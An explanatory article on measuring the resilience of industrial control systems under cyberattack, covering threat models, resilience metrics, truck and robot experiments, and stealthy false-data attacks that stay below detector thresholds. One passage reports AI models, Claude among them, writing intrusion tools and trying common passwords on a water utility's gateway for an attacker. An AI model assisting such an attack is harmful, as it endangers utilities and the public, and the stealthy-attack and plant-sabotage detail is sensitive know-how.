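# Measuring and certifying the resilience of cyber-physical systems under sophisticated attack

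## What does it mean for a cyber-physical system to be resilient to attack?

A cyber-physical system is a physical process that networked computers monitor and control through sensors and actuators. Examples include power grids, waterworks, cars, aircraft and many medical devices. In industry, the computers and networks that run the process are called operational technology (OT), to distinguish them from the company's office computers (IT). Engineers have long designed such systems to survive worn valves, noisy sensors and storms, but designing them to survive skilled attackers is a newer discipline. It became more urgent after 2010, when researchers discovered Stuxnet, a computer worm that made uranium centrifuges in Iran destroy themselves.

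A cyber-physical system is resilient if it can limit its loss of function during an attack that has breached its defences, and then recover. Anyone who calls a plant resilient therefore has to specify the attack and give evidence for the claim.

### A water tank and its control loop

Suppose a town has a water tank five metres deep. A level sensor measures the depth, and every six minutes a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small rugged computer, reads the measurement. At a reading of 2 metres, the PLC starts a pump that fills the tank. At 4 metres it stops the pump, and in between it leaves the pump as it is. At 4.5 metres it sounds an alarm. The PLC also sends the level to a screen in the control room, where an operator can send commands back.

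The figures are invented, but the arrangement is common. Saman Zonouz, a security researcher at Georgia Tech interviewed for AJC's *Georgia water systems were hacked. Were minicomputers the way in?* (2026), compares PLCs to the controllers in home thermostats. Water plants use them to open valves when the water level passes a threshold, or to dose chlorine. The United States has about 152,000 public drinking water systems, many with small staffs. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *How Hackers Attack Municipal Water Systems*, many PLCs have remote connections so that one employee can watch a distant tank and a vendor can diagnose a fault without driving to the site.

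Bulusu (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of research on the resilience of these systems, writes the general loop as three equations:

x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), w(k))

y(k) = h(x(k), v(k))

u(k) = π(x̂(k), r(k))

For the tank, x(k) is the true level at step k, u(k) is the command to the pump, and w(k) is the water the town draws. The function f describes the physics that turns these into the next level. The sensor, h, produces the reading y(k) with measurement error v(k). The control rule π sets the pump command from the estimated level x̂(k) and the target r(k). In this tank the estimate is the reading, but a larger plant computes it from many sensors and a model.

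An attacker can interfere with every symbol in those lines. Opening hydrants changes w. Tampering with the sensor changes y, and a slow false drift can make the estimate wrong. Someone with access to the PLC can raise the stopping level from 4 metres to 6, or replace the firmware that carries out π. Someone on the network can replay yesterday's readings, or delay the stop command until it no longer helps. Attackers can also put false numbers on the operator's screen, which keeps people from stepping in. At US fuel stations in 2026, intruders altered the fuel levels displayed by tank gauges that had no password, according to Kaspersky ICS CERT's *A brief overview of the main incidents in industrial cybersecurity. Q2 2026* (2026). An attack in Muleshoe, Texas, in January 2024 made a real water tank overflow for about 30 to 45 minutes, according to the US Treasury, cited in Hammer's *The Password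 Was Still the Factory Default*.

A neural network could fill several of these roles. It might read the level from a camera image, estimate it from flows and pressures, choose target levels so that the pump runs when electricity is cheap, or check the data for signs of an attack. Bulusu notes that learned components lack the stability of classical controllers and react strongly to deliberately altered inputs.

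It is not very clear how often such a network can act on the plant. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026) reports a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, in which 37% of organisations had deployed or were piloting AI for automation, production optimisation or process control. Of the AI deployments in operation, 26% could write data or commands back to control systems, mostly through a cloud connection, and respondents were unsure about another 26%. The answers record what staff believe about their own plants, and the number of unsure answers suggests that such beliefs can be unreliable. Michael Hoffman, who wrote the survey report, recommends checking an AI-generated setpoint (a target value such as a level or temperature) as strictly as an operator's input. The control system should reject values outside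 the equipment's limits and cap how fast a value can change, and a person should approve anything that affects safety. In the tank, the PLC would reject a stopping level of 6 metres whoever sent it.

### Safety, security, robustness and resilience

Safety concerns harm, whatever causes it. A mechanical float that cuts the pump's power at 4.5 metres makes the tank safer against both a stuck relay and a hacker. Security concerns unauthorised access and change, so a password on the PLC is a security measure. Robustness is the ability to keep behaving correctly under a stated range of disturbances or manipulated inputs, such as keeping the level below 4.5 metres as long as the sensor is wrong by no more than 10 centimetres. Resilience concerns how much water the town loses, and for how long, once the pump is doing what the attacker wants. Bulusu uses "resilience" more broadly, to include acceptable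 behaviour under random disturbances and the means for operators to find out why a failure happened.

An attack on an Israeli food producer in May 2026 shows how far these properties can diverge. Profero, the security firm that handled the response, attributed it to Cyber Isnaad Front, which it describes as an Iranian state-directed persona. Cooling Post's *Cyber attacker targets refrigeration plant* describes what happened to the plant's two carbon dioxide refrigeration systems. On the older one, the attacker changed only parameters (setpoints, protection thresholds and alarm limits), and engineers restored it the same night. On the newer one, the attacker also erased the controller configuration that maps each wire to its sensor, compressor or valve, so the engineers had to trace every wire in the electrical panel against the drawings.

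The attacker then switched the valves that hold gas pressure in the newer system to manual and kept them open. Liquid carbon dioxide, which destroys compressors, flowed into the system's compressors and broke three of them, according to Kaspersky ICS CERT's *APT and financial attacks on industrial organizations in Q2 2026* (2026). The relief valves vented the gas as they should, but the plant still lost its cooling. The replacement compressors did not match the originals, so the engineers had to rework the system and refill it, which took most of a week. Recovery from the same attacker's actions in one plant thus took a night in one case and several days in the other. A stored copy of the configuration would presumably have made the wire-tracing unnecessary, but the three compressors would still have needed replacing.

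In the US water sector, resilience has mostly meant sending people to run the equipment by hand. Attackers targeted more than 100 internet-exposed water systems in July 2026, according to the federal count in SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026). Utilities switched off the control computers and operated the equipment manually. Clayton County in Georgia lost water pressure and told residents to boil their water, but restored service within hours, according to CBS News' *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps*. The county's water authority could not yet confirm that the attackers had used its programmable logic controllers (PLCs). In Minot, North Dakota, ransomware at the water plant in March 2026 forced operators to work manually for about 16 hours. Manual control works when the process is slow enough for people to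 respond in time. Joshua Corman of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, worries about a sudden surge in pressure that bursts pipes, which would happen too fast for a crew to prevent by hand.

### Measurements, tests, proofs and certificates

Evidence about any of these properties comes in four forms, which people easily mistake for one another.

A measurement is a number obtained in the field or in an experiment, such as Minot's 16 hours. For the tank, a measurement might be that the town received 70% of its normal supply for six hours. Each measurement describes one system under one attack, and a different attack can produce a very different number.

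A test is a deliberate attempt to make the system fail. An engineer might feed a simulated tank a thousand manipulated sequences of readings and check whether it overflows. Any overflow shows that the design has a weakness. If none occurs, an untested sequence could still cause one, and an attacker can search for that sequence.

A proof covers every case within its assumptions, and the tank is simple enough to allow one. The proof assumes that the sensor is never wrong by more than 0.1 metres, that the pump is the only inflow and raises the level by at most 0.5 metres an hour, and that the true level starts below 4 metres. At each check, the PLC lets the pump keep running only if the reading is below 4 metres, which means that the true level is below 4.1 metres. The next check is six minutes later, and the level can rise by at most 0.05 metres in that time. So the level never reaches 4.15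 metres, whatever the pattern of demand and whatever the sensor errors within the limit. If an attacker freezes the reading at 3 metres while the pump is running, the proof is still mathematically correct, but its first assumption is false, so it no longer applies to the tank. The pump keeps running, the tank can be full four hours later, and the alarm never sounds because it depends on the same reading.

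Certification is formal approval by an authorised body that a product or organisation meets a standard, so it establishes only what the standard requires. If the standard requires passwords and an update procedure, certification shows that a programmable logic controller (PLC) has them, but not whether the tank it controls can overflow.

### Why an attack is not a random fault

Bulusu distinguishes between faults, errors and failures. A fault is a deviation in a signal, an error is the resulting deviation in the estimated state, and a failure occurs when the error spreads until the system violates a safety or mission requirement. A worn sensor and a hacked sensor can both start this sequence, but an attacker chooses the fault, so much of the arithmetic of reliability engineering doesn't apply to attacks.

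Suppose the utility adds a second level sensor, and each sensor fails on one day in a thousand. If the failures are independent, both fail on one day in a million. But an attacker who controls the PLC that reads both sensors can falsify both readings at once, so that figure doesn't apply to an attack. Compromises at different plants may not be independent either. The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) points out that several victims had similar network arrangements from outside providers, so a method that works on one customer may work on another.

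An attacker can also choose when to strike. A pump that breaks at random will usually break on an unremarkable day, but an attacker who wants to cut off a town's water will stop it when the tank is low and demand is high. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* describes attacks on Polish energy facilities, including renewable energy plants, on 29 December 2025, during a period of low temperatures and snowstorms. CERT Polska's *Follow-up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* reports that an attack that same morning on the control systems of a plant that heats the homes of about 50,000 people shut down a steam turbine. It is uncertain whether the attackers chose the date for the weather, but a defender has to plan as if they did.

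Attackers also learn, so a failure rate measured in one year can be a poor guide to how a system will withstand later attacks. In 2023, CyberAv3ngers, a group linked to Iran, was putting slogans on operators' screens. ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026) summarises an investigation by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, which found that the group had since spent 18 months assembling tools to rewrite control logic and fake the values operators see. From March to June 2026, the group added the software of another equipment family to one of its servers every month.

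An attack also differs from a fault such as a worn bearing because the attacker tries to hide it. The CyberAv3ngers servers ran legitimate engineering software, so their traffic resembled an engineer's normal session. Bulusu describes false sensor signals that resemble the noise a filter is designed to handle. An attack that stays below a detector's alarm threshold is called a stealthy attack, and control engineers can calculate how much harm it can do. In the SANS survey, only 18% of respondents were very confident that their tools could detect and respond to an AI-enabled attack.

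### Threat models and sophistication

A claim about resilience needs a description of the attacker, because the attacker chooses what to do. A threat model describes what the attacker knows, can reach, can change and wants. How much of this is realistic depends largely on the attacker's time, money, people and tools. For the tank, one threat model is a stranger who knows the make of the PLC, finds it through an internet scan, has an afternoon and wants a screenshot to post. Another is a team that has the piping drawings, a year to prepare and control of both the sensor and the operator's screen, and wants to empty the tank during a fire. The bound of 4.15 metres holds against an attacker who can only change the reading by 10 centimetres, but it fails if either of these attackers takes over the PLC.

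Owners can misjudge what access an attacker has. CISA, the US agency for cybersecurity and infrastructure security, warned that the attackers of July 2026 were getting in through cellular modems that operators, vendors or contractors had installed and that might not be in any inventory. They changed passwords and network addresses to lock operators out, which was enough to cause boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation. The attacks took very little skill because, according to Corman, nobody had set a password in most cases.

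We can infer little about an attacker's sophistication from how easily they got in. The attacker at the refrigeration plant used ordinary settings, in a combination that only someone who understood the equipment would choose, and ran no malicious program on the controllers. CyberAv3ngers also got in through controllers that anyone could reach. After entry, a sophisticated attacker shows knowledge of the process, patience, the ability to adapt and stay hidden, and the means to do all this at several sites. Industrial standards use a similar scale of attackers to define security levels.

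### Knowledge of the process, and what AI adds

Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* argues that engineering knowledge has been scarce among attackers. Sending a write command to a controller has been easy for years, but knowing which valve position sends liquid into a compressor takes refrigeration engineering. The article compares the Israeli plant case with ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli water treatment and desalination plants. The routine that spreads ZionSiphon by USB stick is finished, but its function for raising chlorine and pressure only adds text to a file, and a mistake in its targeting check makes the program delete itself. By contrast, fast16, sabotage software from 2005 that falsified engineering simulations, contained a condition that few people could have written. One of its mechanisms acted only when the simulated material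 exceeded 30 grams per cubic centimetre, a density that uranium reaches under the compression of a nuclear weapon.

The argument is persuasive for complicated plants and weaker for simple ones. An attacker needs no special training to know that a pump that never stops will overfill a tank. The FBI lists loss of pressure and flooding among the effects at water utilities. NDTV's *Iran Dials Up Cyber Attack Pressure, Targets Supermarkets, Water Systems* reports that intruders remotely raised the temperature of hundreds of refrigerators in European grocery stores to as high as 49 °C. Spoiling food this way requires only access to the controls and a change to the temperature setpoint.

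AI could loosen the limit where it still holds. The best-documented attempt was at the water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, one target of a campaign against government bodies between December 2025 and February 2026. The attacker used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models for much of the technical work, including a 17,000-line program, written by Claude, for moving through the network and collecting passwords. The attacker was looking for data to steal, but Claude identified an industrial gateway connected to the utility's OT as a valuable target and, when told to attack it, tried common passwords without success. The security company Dragos, which examined the intrusion, found no new techniques against industrial systems and no evidence that the attacker got into the utility's OT, according to WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems*.

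In the Monterrey case, Claude recognised what the gateway was and why it mattered, which the attacker had not known. But the attacker never got far enough to need to know which pump to stop, so the case doesn't show how well a model would have answered. Help Net Security therefore goes a little too far in concluding that the model supplied exactly what attackers had been missing. One failure with the models available that winter also doesn't show what later models will be unable to do. Kaspersky ICS CERT expects AI tools to soon close the skill gap between today's clumsy attackers and the specialists of the past, because industrial firms increasingly use public models for OT problems and the models are accumulating knowledge of the field.

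The US government's evidence concerns an earlier step, the writing of attack tools. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*, a joint advisory issued by NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA on 19 August 2026, describes attackers using internet scanning services to find exposed Siemens controllers, and AI to write scripts around a freely available library that implements the controllers' communication protocol. The scripts pose as monitoring tools and can read and write the controller's memory, configuration and ladder logic (the program that runs the process). The agencies judge that AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to build such tools. They describe the activity as probable reconnaissance and preparation, and report no physical damage from it. However, an attacker who doesn't know how a particular plant works can learn some of this by reading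 a controller's memory. The targeted models include the F-series of the S7-1500, which are safety controllers. If a plant relies on one of these for emergency shutdown, an attacker who can rewrite the program that runs the process may also be able to rewrite the shutdown logic.

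## How are damage and recovery measured during an attack?

Suppose an attack cuts the supply from the town's water tank to 70% of normal for six hours. To compare this with another attack, or with the same attack on a better-defended tank, an engineer has to combine the depth and duration of the loss in one measure. Engineers usually do this by plotting the system's performance over time and measuring the area under the curve.

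### The area under the curve

The calculation starts from the system's mission. Let A(t) be the amount of the mission that the system has accomplished by time t, such as litres of water delivered or kilometres driven. Functionality, F(t), is the rate at which A(t) grows, so F(t) = dA/dt. Kott and Linkov (2021), in *To Improve Cyber Resilience, Measure It*, tentatively define the resilience R of a system over a mission of length T as

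R = (area under F from 0 to T) / (F(0) × T)

where F(0) is the functionality before the attack. A system that loses nothing scores 1, and a system that stops at the start and never recovers scores 0. Over one day, the tank gives 18 hours of normal supply and 6 hours at 70%, so R = (18 + 4.2)/24 = 0.925. *Quantitative Resilience Modeling for Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2025) describes this kind of average as the basis of most research on measuring cyber resilience.

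The length of the mission and the definition of functionality, F, both chosen by the engineer before any attack, heavily affect the score. If the mission lasts a week instead of a day, the same six hours of reduced supply give a score of 0.989. In Minot, operators ran the water plant by hand for 16 hours. There might be hardly any loss if F is the water delivered, but the loss could be total for those hours if F is the share of the plant under automatic control. Ligo, Kott and Linkov (2021), in *How to Measure Cyber Resilience of an Autonomous Agent*, recommend measuring the mission rather than the technical performance of the equipment. They cite a simulation of a military system in which an attack halved the system's performance without significantly affecting the mission.

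Even with both choices settled, very different attacks can produce the same score. Take two missions of 800 seconds. In one, the system loses all function for 200 seconds and then works normally again. In the other, it runs at 75% from beginning to end. Both score 0.75. Three further numbers separate them, if we take half of normal functionality as the safe limit:

| | Total outage for 200 s | 75% throughout |
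|---|---|---|
| Area score R | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Deepest loss | 100% | 25% |
| Time below the safe limit | 200 s | 0 s |
| Recovery time | 200 s | No recovery during the mission |

The two missions are about equally bad for a truck delivering cargo, since it covers the same distance in both. For a patient on a ventilator, 200 seconds without air could be fatal, while a 25% reduction might be survivable. But the system running at 75% has not recovered at all, and its owner can't tell from the score whether it ever will.

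Some researchers therefore report several numbers separately. Wu and Rodriguez (2026), in *A Mission-Centric Cyber-Resilience Benchmark*, study a stationary vehicle that runs its equipment from a battery with the engine off. Their simulated attacker falsifies the battery's reported charge. They measure how long the vehicle can keep operating, how well it serves its critical equipment, how much equipment it has to switch off (weighted by priority), its exposure to unsafe voltage, and the delay before detection. Small falsifications had little effect on the mission, and medium ones shortened the vehicle's endurance by an amount that a simple formula predicts well. Large ones disabled the safeguard that relies on the charge reading.

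### A model of malware and defences

The area measures the total loss, but not how much of it came from a strong attack and how much from a weak defence. Kott, Weisman and Vandekerckhove (2023), in *Mathematical Modeling of Cyber Resilience*, try to separate the two. Their work is part of a US Army Research Laboratory project that uses a military truck as its example. They call everything that resists an attack or helps the truck recover "bonware", including the truck's physical features. For instance, an engine that heats up slowly gives the truck some protection against false temperature readings.

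The model is a single equation:

dF/dt = (F_N − F)·B − F·M

F_N is normal functionality, M is the effect of the malware and B is the effect of the defences. The malware destroys functionality in proportion to what is left (F·M), while the defences restore it in proportion to what is missing, (F_N − F)·B. If M and B stay constant, functionality settles at the level where the two effects cancel out. Setting dF/dt to zero gives F_N·B = F·(M + B), so the steady state is

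F∞ = F_N·B / (M + B)

With M = 0.02 and B = 0.06 per second, F∞ is 0.06/0.08, or 75%, of normal (F_N). The loss relative to normal is M/(M + B), or 25%. The right-hand side of Equation 7 in the preprint is correct, but the left-hand side divides the loss by F∞ instead of F_N. As printed, the left-hand side equals M/B, which is 33% in this example.

The sum M + B determines how quickly the system reaches its steady state. In the example, functionality starts at normal and follows 0.75 + 0.25e^(−0.08t), falling to 84% after 12.5 seconds and about 75% after a minute. If the defences then remove the malware, M becomes zero. The remaining shortfall shrinks at 6% per second, and functionality returns to 99% after about 54 seconds. If the malware remains, full recovery is impossible however strong the defences are. Even holding the system at 95% of normal requires B to be 19 times M.

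Researchers have to estimate M and B from a recorded curve, and quite different pairs of values can fit the same curve. The pair 0.2 and 0.6 also gives a steady state of 75% but reaches it ten times as fast. If the recording is too noisy or too heavily smoothed to show the first few seconds, researchers can't tell which pair is right. Weisman, Kott and Vandekerckhove (2023), in *Piecewise Linear and Stochastic Models for the Analysis of Cyber Resilience*, found a severe case in a version of the model where M and B change steadily over time. They generated artificial data from known values and tried to recover those values. The fitted curve followed the data well, but the estimated rate at which the malware weakened was 77 times the true rate.

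### The truck experiment

*An Experimentation Infrastructure for Quantitative Measurements of Cyber Resilience* (Ellis, Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes a test bed built to supply the model with data. Its physical part is PASTA, a Toyota product for security research that contains the electronic controllers of a car. The truck, a light military vehicle with six driven wheels, is simulated in Unity, a program for making video games. An automated driver steers it over a 151-kilometre course. When the driver presses the accelerator, Army software passes the command to the physical controllers and returns their response to the simulated engine, so an attack on the controllers changes how the truck drives.

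In the published case study, the attack targets the controller of the engine's cooling fan. PASTA has no such controller, so the researchers wrote one in software, and they imitated the effect of malware without using any. Once the attack starts, the fan can't switch off. It uses about 50 horsepower, which cuts the torque available to the wheels by about a quarter. The defence monitors the coolant temperature, waits to confirm that any anomaly persists, and then reinstalls the fan controller's software, which takes the controller offline for 20 seconds.

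Each run lasted 800 seconds. The attack began at 283 seconds in one run and at 619 seconds in the other, and the researchers compared the truck's fuel efficiency with that of a run without an attack:

| | Earlier attack | Later attack |
|---|---|---|
| Start of attack | 283 s | 619 s |
| First visible effect | 307 s | 669 s |
| Start of recovery | 408 s | 774 s |
| Loss of area | 10.76% | 11.42% |
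| Fitted M | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| Fitted B | 0.048 | 0.046 |

The two columns are similar, which is encouraging because the same attack on the same truck should give about the same result. However, the losses cover only the period when the attacked truck's curve differs from the normal one, which for the later attack is at most the last 131 seconds. That attack's loss would be about 2% over the full 800 seconds, assuming fairly steady normal fuel efficiency. Its run also ends 26 seconds after recovery begins, so it leaves out part of the recovery.

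The fitted values are hard to reconcile with the measured losses. If M is 0.008 per second and acts alone for 105 seconds, as the fit for the later attack implies, functionality falls to 43% of normal and the loss over those 105 seconds averages 32%. The measured loss was about a third of that. Ellis and colleagues give no unit for M and B, so a different unit of time might explain the gap. Their definition of functionality also seems wrong. They divide fuel efficiency under attack by the normal or the attacked value, "whichever is lower", but this ratio is never less than 1, so they presumably meant the higher.

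A truck's crew also cares about more than fuel efficiency. For missions with several goals, Ellis and colleagues propose combining the scores by a root mean square, which rates uneven results higher than a plain average does. With two equally important goals, a truck that drives perfectly but has lost all communication would score 0.71 instead of 0.5. The researchers planned to repeat the experiments with a real vehicle to see how closely the simulated one matches it.

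### What a good measure should do

Kott and Linkov propose four tests for any measure of resilience. Repeated measurements of the same system should give about the same value, and so should measurements on similar missions. Significantly stronger defences should raise the score, and significantly stronger attacks should lower it. A measure that fails one of these tests may still be sound, because a new defence can give attackers another way in, interfere with existing defences, or disable critical software while responding to an attack. In the truck, a defence that reinstalled the fan controller's software at every false alarm would keep taking the controller out of service. Kott and Linkov ask for a plausible explanation of any failure and, if there is none, a better method.

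The two truck runs provide evidence only about repeatability and, to a small extent, consistency between missions. Both used the same defence and attack strength, so they can't show whether the score moves in the right direction when either changes.

Kott and Linkov define a measurement as an objective and empirical quantification of something that happens to an actual or representative system. Their model is the fatigue test in materials science, in which an engineer bends a metal sample repeatedly until it breaks. Simulations and checklists don't meet the definition. They call red-team exercises, in which skilled people attack a system with its owner's permission, "very important" but "not measurements". The truck experiment is a borderline case, since the controllers were real but the truck and the attack were not.

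Ligo and colleagues give practical reasons for the same view of red teams. An exercise is expensive, so an organisation usually runs only one, which is too few for statistics. The outcome depends on the skill and ingenuity of the people involved. On a live system, red teams usually have to avoid disrupting anything critical, and they concentrate on getting in and on whether anyone notices, so recovery gets little attention. The same caution applies when experts attack formally verified software. A failed attack can't be converted into a resilience score, although a successful one is still strong evidence of a weakness.

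### Expert scores and simulated robots

Many organisations can't repeatedly attack their own plant to measure the effects, but they can ask experts to assess it. The best-known scheme for this is the cyber-resilience matrix, which Ligo and colleagues reproduce in full. Its columns are the abilities to prepare for an attack, absorb it, recover from it and adapt afterwards. Its rows are physical equipment, information, the way people make decisions, and the social organisation around the system. Experts assess each of the 16 combinations. For physical preparation, for example, they look for redundant equipment. For decisions while absorbing an attack, they consider whether staff can judge if the mission can continue.

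The matrix covers things that don't show up in a curve of F(t) until something goes wrong, such as whether employees know whom to call. It also includes adaptation, which a single experiment can't capture. But it has no common scale, so a plant with 12 cells rated good is not measurably more resilient than one with 10. Ligo and colleagues point out that if experts supply probabilities instead, overconfidence can make the estimates wildly inaccurate. Scores of this kind are much more useful for finding gaps than for showing that a new defence works.

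A robotics project replaces the expert's judgement with a formula. *A Formal Resilience Framework for Cyber-Physical Embodied Systems under Device-Level Cyberattacks* (Giaretta, 2026) defines a robot as resilient if no compromised device is essential to its current task or to keeping the robot intact, and its overall performance stays above a threshold. A robot that fails either condition still counts as resilient if available repairs can make it meet both. Imrell, Miotto and colleagues (2026), in *RobResilience*, programmed these rules into a simulated two-armed robot and ran eight attack scenarios. The robot continually checks the conditions to decide whether to carry on, repair itself or stop.

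The weak point is the performance figure, because the robot doesn't measure it. It calculates e^(−(a·m + b·n)), where m is the number of compromised essential devices, n is the number of other compromised devices, and the researchers choose a and b. In two of the scenarios, an attacker stops both arms while the robot is only driving to a destination. With b = 0.04, the formula gives a performance of about 0.92, which is acceptable, and the robot finishes. With b = 0.20, it gives 0.67, below the threshold of 0.72, and the robot halts. The robot and the attack are identical, so the whole difference comes from a number that the researchers typed in. (The paper's list of parameters has 0.20 for both scenarios, but this can't be right for the one with the higher score.)

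Imrell and colleagues tested that the program follows the definitions, and the scenarios broadly support this, although the paper's text and summary table conflict on whether the robot completed one of the tasks. The researchers acknowledge that the attacks are symbolic messages, the detector notices every attack, and repairs always work. They leave repeated runs for later. Because detection is perfect, the results can't show how the robot would cope with an attacker who stays hidden. More usefully, they measured the delay in a scenario where the robot repaired a compromised wheel, and the task took 1.8 seconds, or 9%, longer than normal.

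### Expected and actual recovery

Security leaders seem more confident than practitioners that plants could keep running through a cyberattack. In November 2026, the SANS Institute published its survey of security in industrial control systems and operational technology (OT). Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* compares the answers of security leaders with those of 696 practitioners. Every leader expected the plant to keep running if attackers compromised the company's entire IT network. Of these leaders, 38% expected to run indefinitely with the control systems cut off from IT, and 62% expected to run for a time under manual control. Only 15% of the practitioners said their critical processes could run safely by hand for more than 48 hours, and 40% didn't know.

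These answers don't strictly contradict each other, since "for a time" might mean a day, and the sample of leaders was smaller. The leaders' confidence is harder to reconcile with what the organisations had experienced. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds*, 34% of the organisations had suffered at least one incident in the past year, up from 22% the year before. Of those incidents, 72% caused downtime, and the longest shutdown lasted a year. Yet only 14% of the leaders reported routine technical checks of their defences.

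Among organisations that test their recovery plans at least once a year and fully include industrial systems in them, 46% said they could restore their most critical facility within a day, compared with 27% of all respondents. Testing may well speed up recovery, but both figures are self-assessments, so the gap could reflect greater confidence rather than faster recovery. One reason for caution comes from a Honeywell survey, reported in Help Net Security's *Your security program knows about the firewall* (2026), in which organisations with clean compliance audits were more confident of recovering than those with failures or findings, but had suffered significant incidents about as often (74% against 73%).

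Honeywell also asked its 603 respondents about downtime, which averaged 16.2 hours in their most significant incidents. Of those with a good equipment inventory, 42% were running again within six hours, compared with 25% of the others. The second group had only 91 members, and organisations with good inventories probably do other things well too. But the figures are better evidence than a forecast because respondents were recalling real recoveries.

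Measured recovery time also depends on when the measurement starts. In the SANS survey, organisations detected only 41% of incidents within 24 hours, so a recovery time counted from detection can leave out a day or more of the attack. The SANS Institute separately says that recovery stalls in the last phase of an incident, from containing the attacker to repairing the damage. Shankar Somasundaram, whose company Asimily sells inventories of connected devices, has seen some recoveries take a few days longer than planned and others overrun by months. In Help Net Security's *The energy sector's OT cybersecurity talent is retiring* (2026), he describes plants that had a backup of a controller but no longer employed the engineer who knew why the controller was set up that way. He says a backup that nobody has ever restored to a live controller is closer to a guess than to a recovery capability.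 A plant can measure its recovery time, at least for one controller and one kind of damage, by restoring that controller from its backup and timing the work.

### Every score depends on the attacks

The main objection to all these scores is that people read them as properties of the system, when they also depend on the attack. Ligo and colleagues point out that, under the area measure, a system that recovers fully from one attack will score lower if it then suffers a longer or more intense one, even though the system hasn't changed.

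The choice of attack can even reverse which of two configurations scores as more resilient. *Quantitative Measurement of Cyber Resilience* (Weisman, Kott and colleagues, 2025) extended the truck experiment to three trucks, five kinds of terrain, four cargo weights, and three attacks plus a baseline without an attack, with 30 runs of every combination, or 7,200 in total. Under the attack on the engine controller, trucks with heavier cargo scored lower wherever cargo made a difference. Under the fan attack, the loss was generally greater with lighter cargo. The 30 runs of each combination differ only in how steadily the driver uses the accelerator, so they show how repeatable the score is for a given attack but don't show what effect a different attack would have.

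Even when B is separated from M, it measures how well a defence works against a particular attack. The truck's defence against the stuck fan relies on the coolant temperature reading. If the malware also falsified that reading, the defence might never start, and B would then be close to zero in the same truck with the same software. An attacker who studies the defence will look for a different attack.

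Ligo and colleagues suggest plotting functionality against the attacker's cumulative effort instead of time, so that two systems can be compared after the same amount of effort. This would be fairer than comparing a system attacked by an amateur with one attacked by a state. However, effort has no agreed unit. Hours of work could serve as one, but AI tools are reducing the hours and expertise needed to write attack software, so a score from one year might not hold the next. The proposal also needs a special rule for a system that nobody attacks, and Ligo and colleagues suggest leaving its resilience undefined.

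The objection is weaker when engineers use the score only to compare two designs under the same attacks, but they still have to decide how to combine the results. Suppose design A scores 0.9 against a fan attack and 0.5 against an engine attack, while design B scores 0.8 and 0.7. If four in five attacks are on the fan, A has the better average, at 0.82 against 0.78. But an attacker who knows both designs will attack the engine, where B is clearly better. When the attacker can choose, the lowest score is more informative than the average, but it covers only the attacks that somebody thought of trying. To go beyond those, engineers have to search for the most damaging attack or calculate its effect, which control theory allows them to do for attacks that stay below a detector's alarm threshold.

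## How much harm can an attacker do without raising an alarm?

Control engineers can calculate the most harm an attacker can do without raising an alarm if they have a model of the plant, a rule for raising the alarm and a limit on what the attacker can change. They treat this as an optimisation problem in which the attacker chooses the false data that do the most damage without triggering the alarm. *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (Anand, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reviews two decades of this work, most of which uses linear models, where doubling an input doubles its effect.

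### The residual and the alarm threshold

In a linear model, the equations of the control loop become

x(k+1) = A·x(k) + B·ũ(k) + w(k)

y(k) = C·x(k) + v(k)

The matrices A, B and C describe how the plant evolves, how the actuators affect it and what the sensors measure. The controller sends the command u(k), and the actuators receive ũ(k). The sensors send y(k), and the controller receives ỹ(k). An attacker adds false data to some of these channels, so that ũ = u + a_u and ỹ = y + a_y. Without an attack, a_u and a_y are zero.

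To detect false data, an estimator runs a copy of the model alongside the plant and corrects it with each new reading:

z(k) = ỹ(k) − C·x̂(k)

x̂(k+1) = A·x̂(k) + B·u(k) + K·z(k)

The residual z(k) is the difference between the reading and the model's prediction, and K sets how strongly the residual corrects the estimate x̂. The detector raises an alarm when the residual exceeds a threshold τ.

Suppose the town's water utility installs such an estimator, with K = 0.1 and a threshold of 20 centimetres, and the PLC controls the pump by the estimated level. An attacker who controls the level sensor and knows the estimate can always report a level 20 centimetres below the estimate. This doesn't trigger the alarm, but each false reading pulls the estimate another 2 centimetres below the true level. At ten checks an hour, the gap reaches 1 metre after five hours. The PLC, which should stop the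 pump at 4 metres, then lets it run until the tank is full at 5 metres, unless a mechanical float cuts the power first.

A CUSUM (cumulative sum) detector subtracts an allowance from each residual and keeps a running total of what is left. With an allowance of 5 centimetres, the attacker can hold the residual at 5 centimetres indefinitely without raising an alarm, but opening the same gap takes 20 hours instead of 5. That gives the operators more time to look at the tank. A smaller allowance or a lower threshold causes more false alarms, since ordinary sensor errors also produce residuals.

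### Maximum damage and minimum effort

The impact metric is the greatest performance loss that a stealthy attack can cause:

maximise J(a), subject to D(z) ≤ τ

Here J is the performance loss, such as the distance between the tank's level and its target, and D is the detector's rule for turning residuals into a single number. J could also be the lost area under the functionality curve.

For the resource metric, the engineer picks a target, such as one sensor j, and finds the least an attacker needs in order to falsify it and stay hidden:

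minimise the number of falsified channels, subject to D(z) ≤ τ and a_j ≠ 0

Some versions minimise the size of the false data instead of the number of channels. Anand and colleagues use an electric motor to show why falsifying one channel is often not enough. At a given speed, a motor can produce only a limited amount of torque, so an attacker who falsifies the speed alone may report a combination that the motor can't produce. To stay hidden, the attacker has to falsify the torque as well.

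Both calculations usually make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that the attacker knows the plant, the controller, the detector and its threshold. The assumption that only hidden attacks matter is more doubtful. Anand and colleagues justify it by arguing that operators can deal effectively with an attacker they have detected. But the people who attacked US water systems in July 2026 locked operators out without trying to hide, and liquid carbon dioxide can break a compressor while an alarm is sounding. The impact metric is therefore a limit only on the damage an attacker can do without raising an alarm, and an attacker who doesn't mind being detected may do more.

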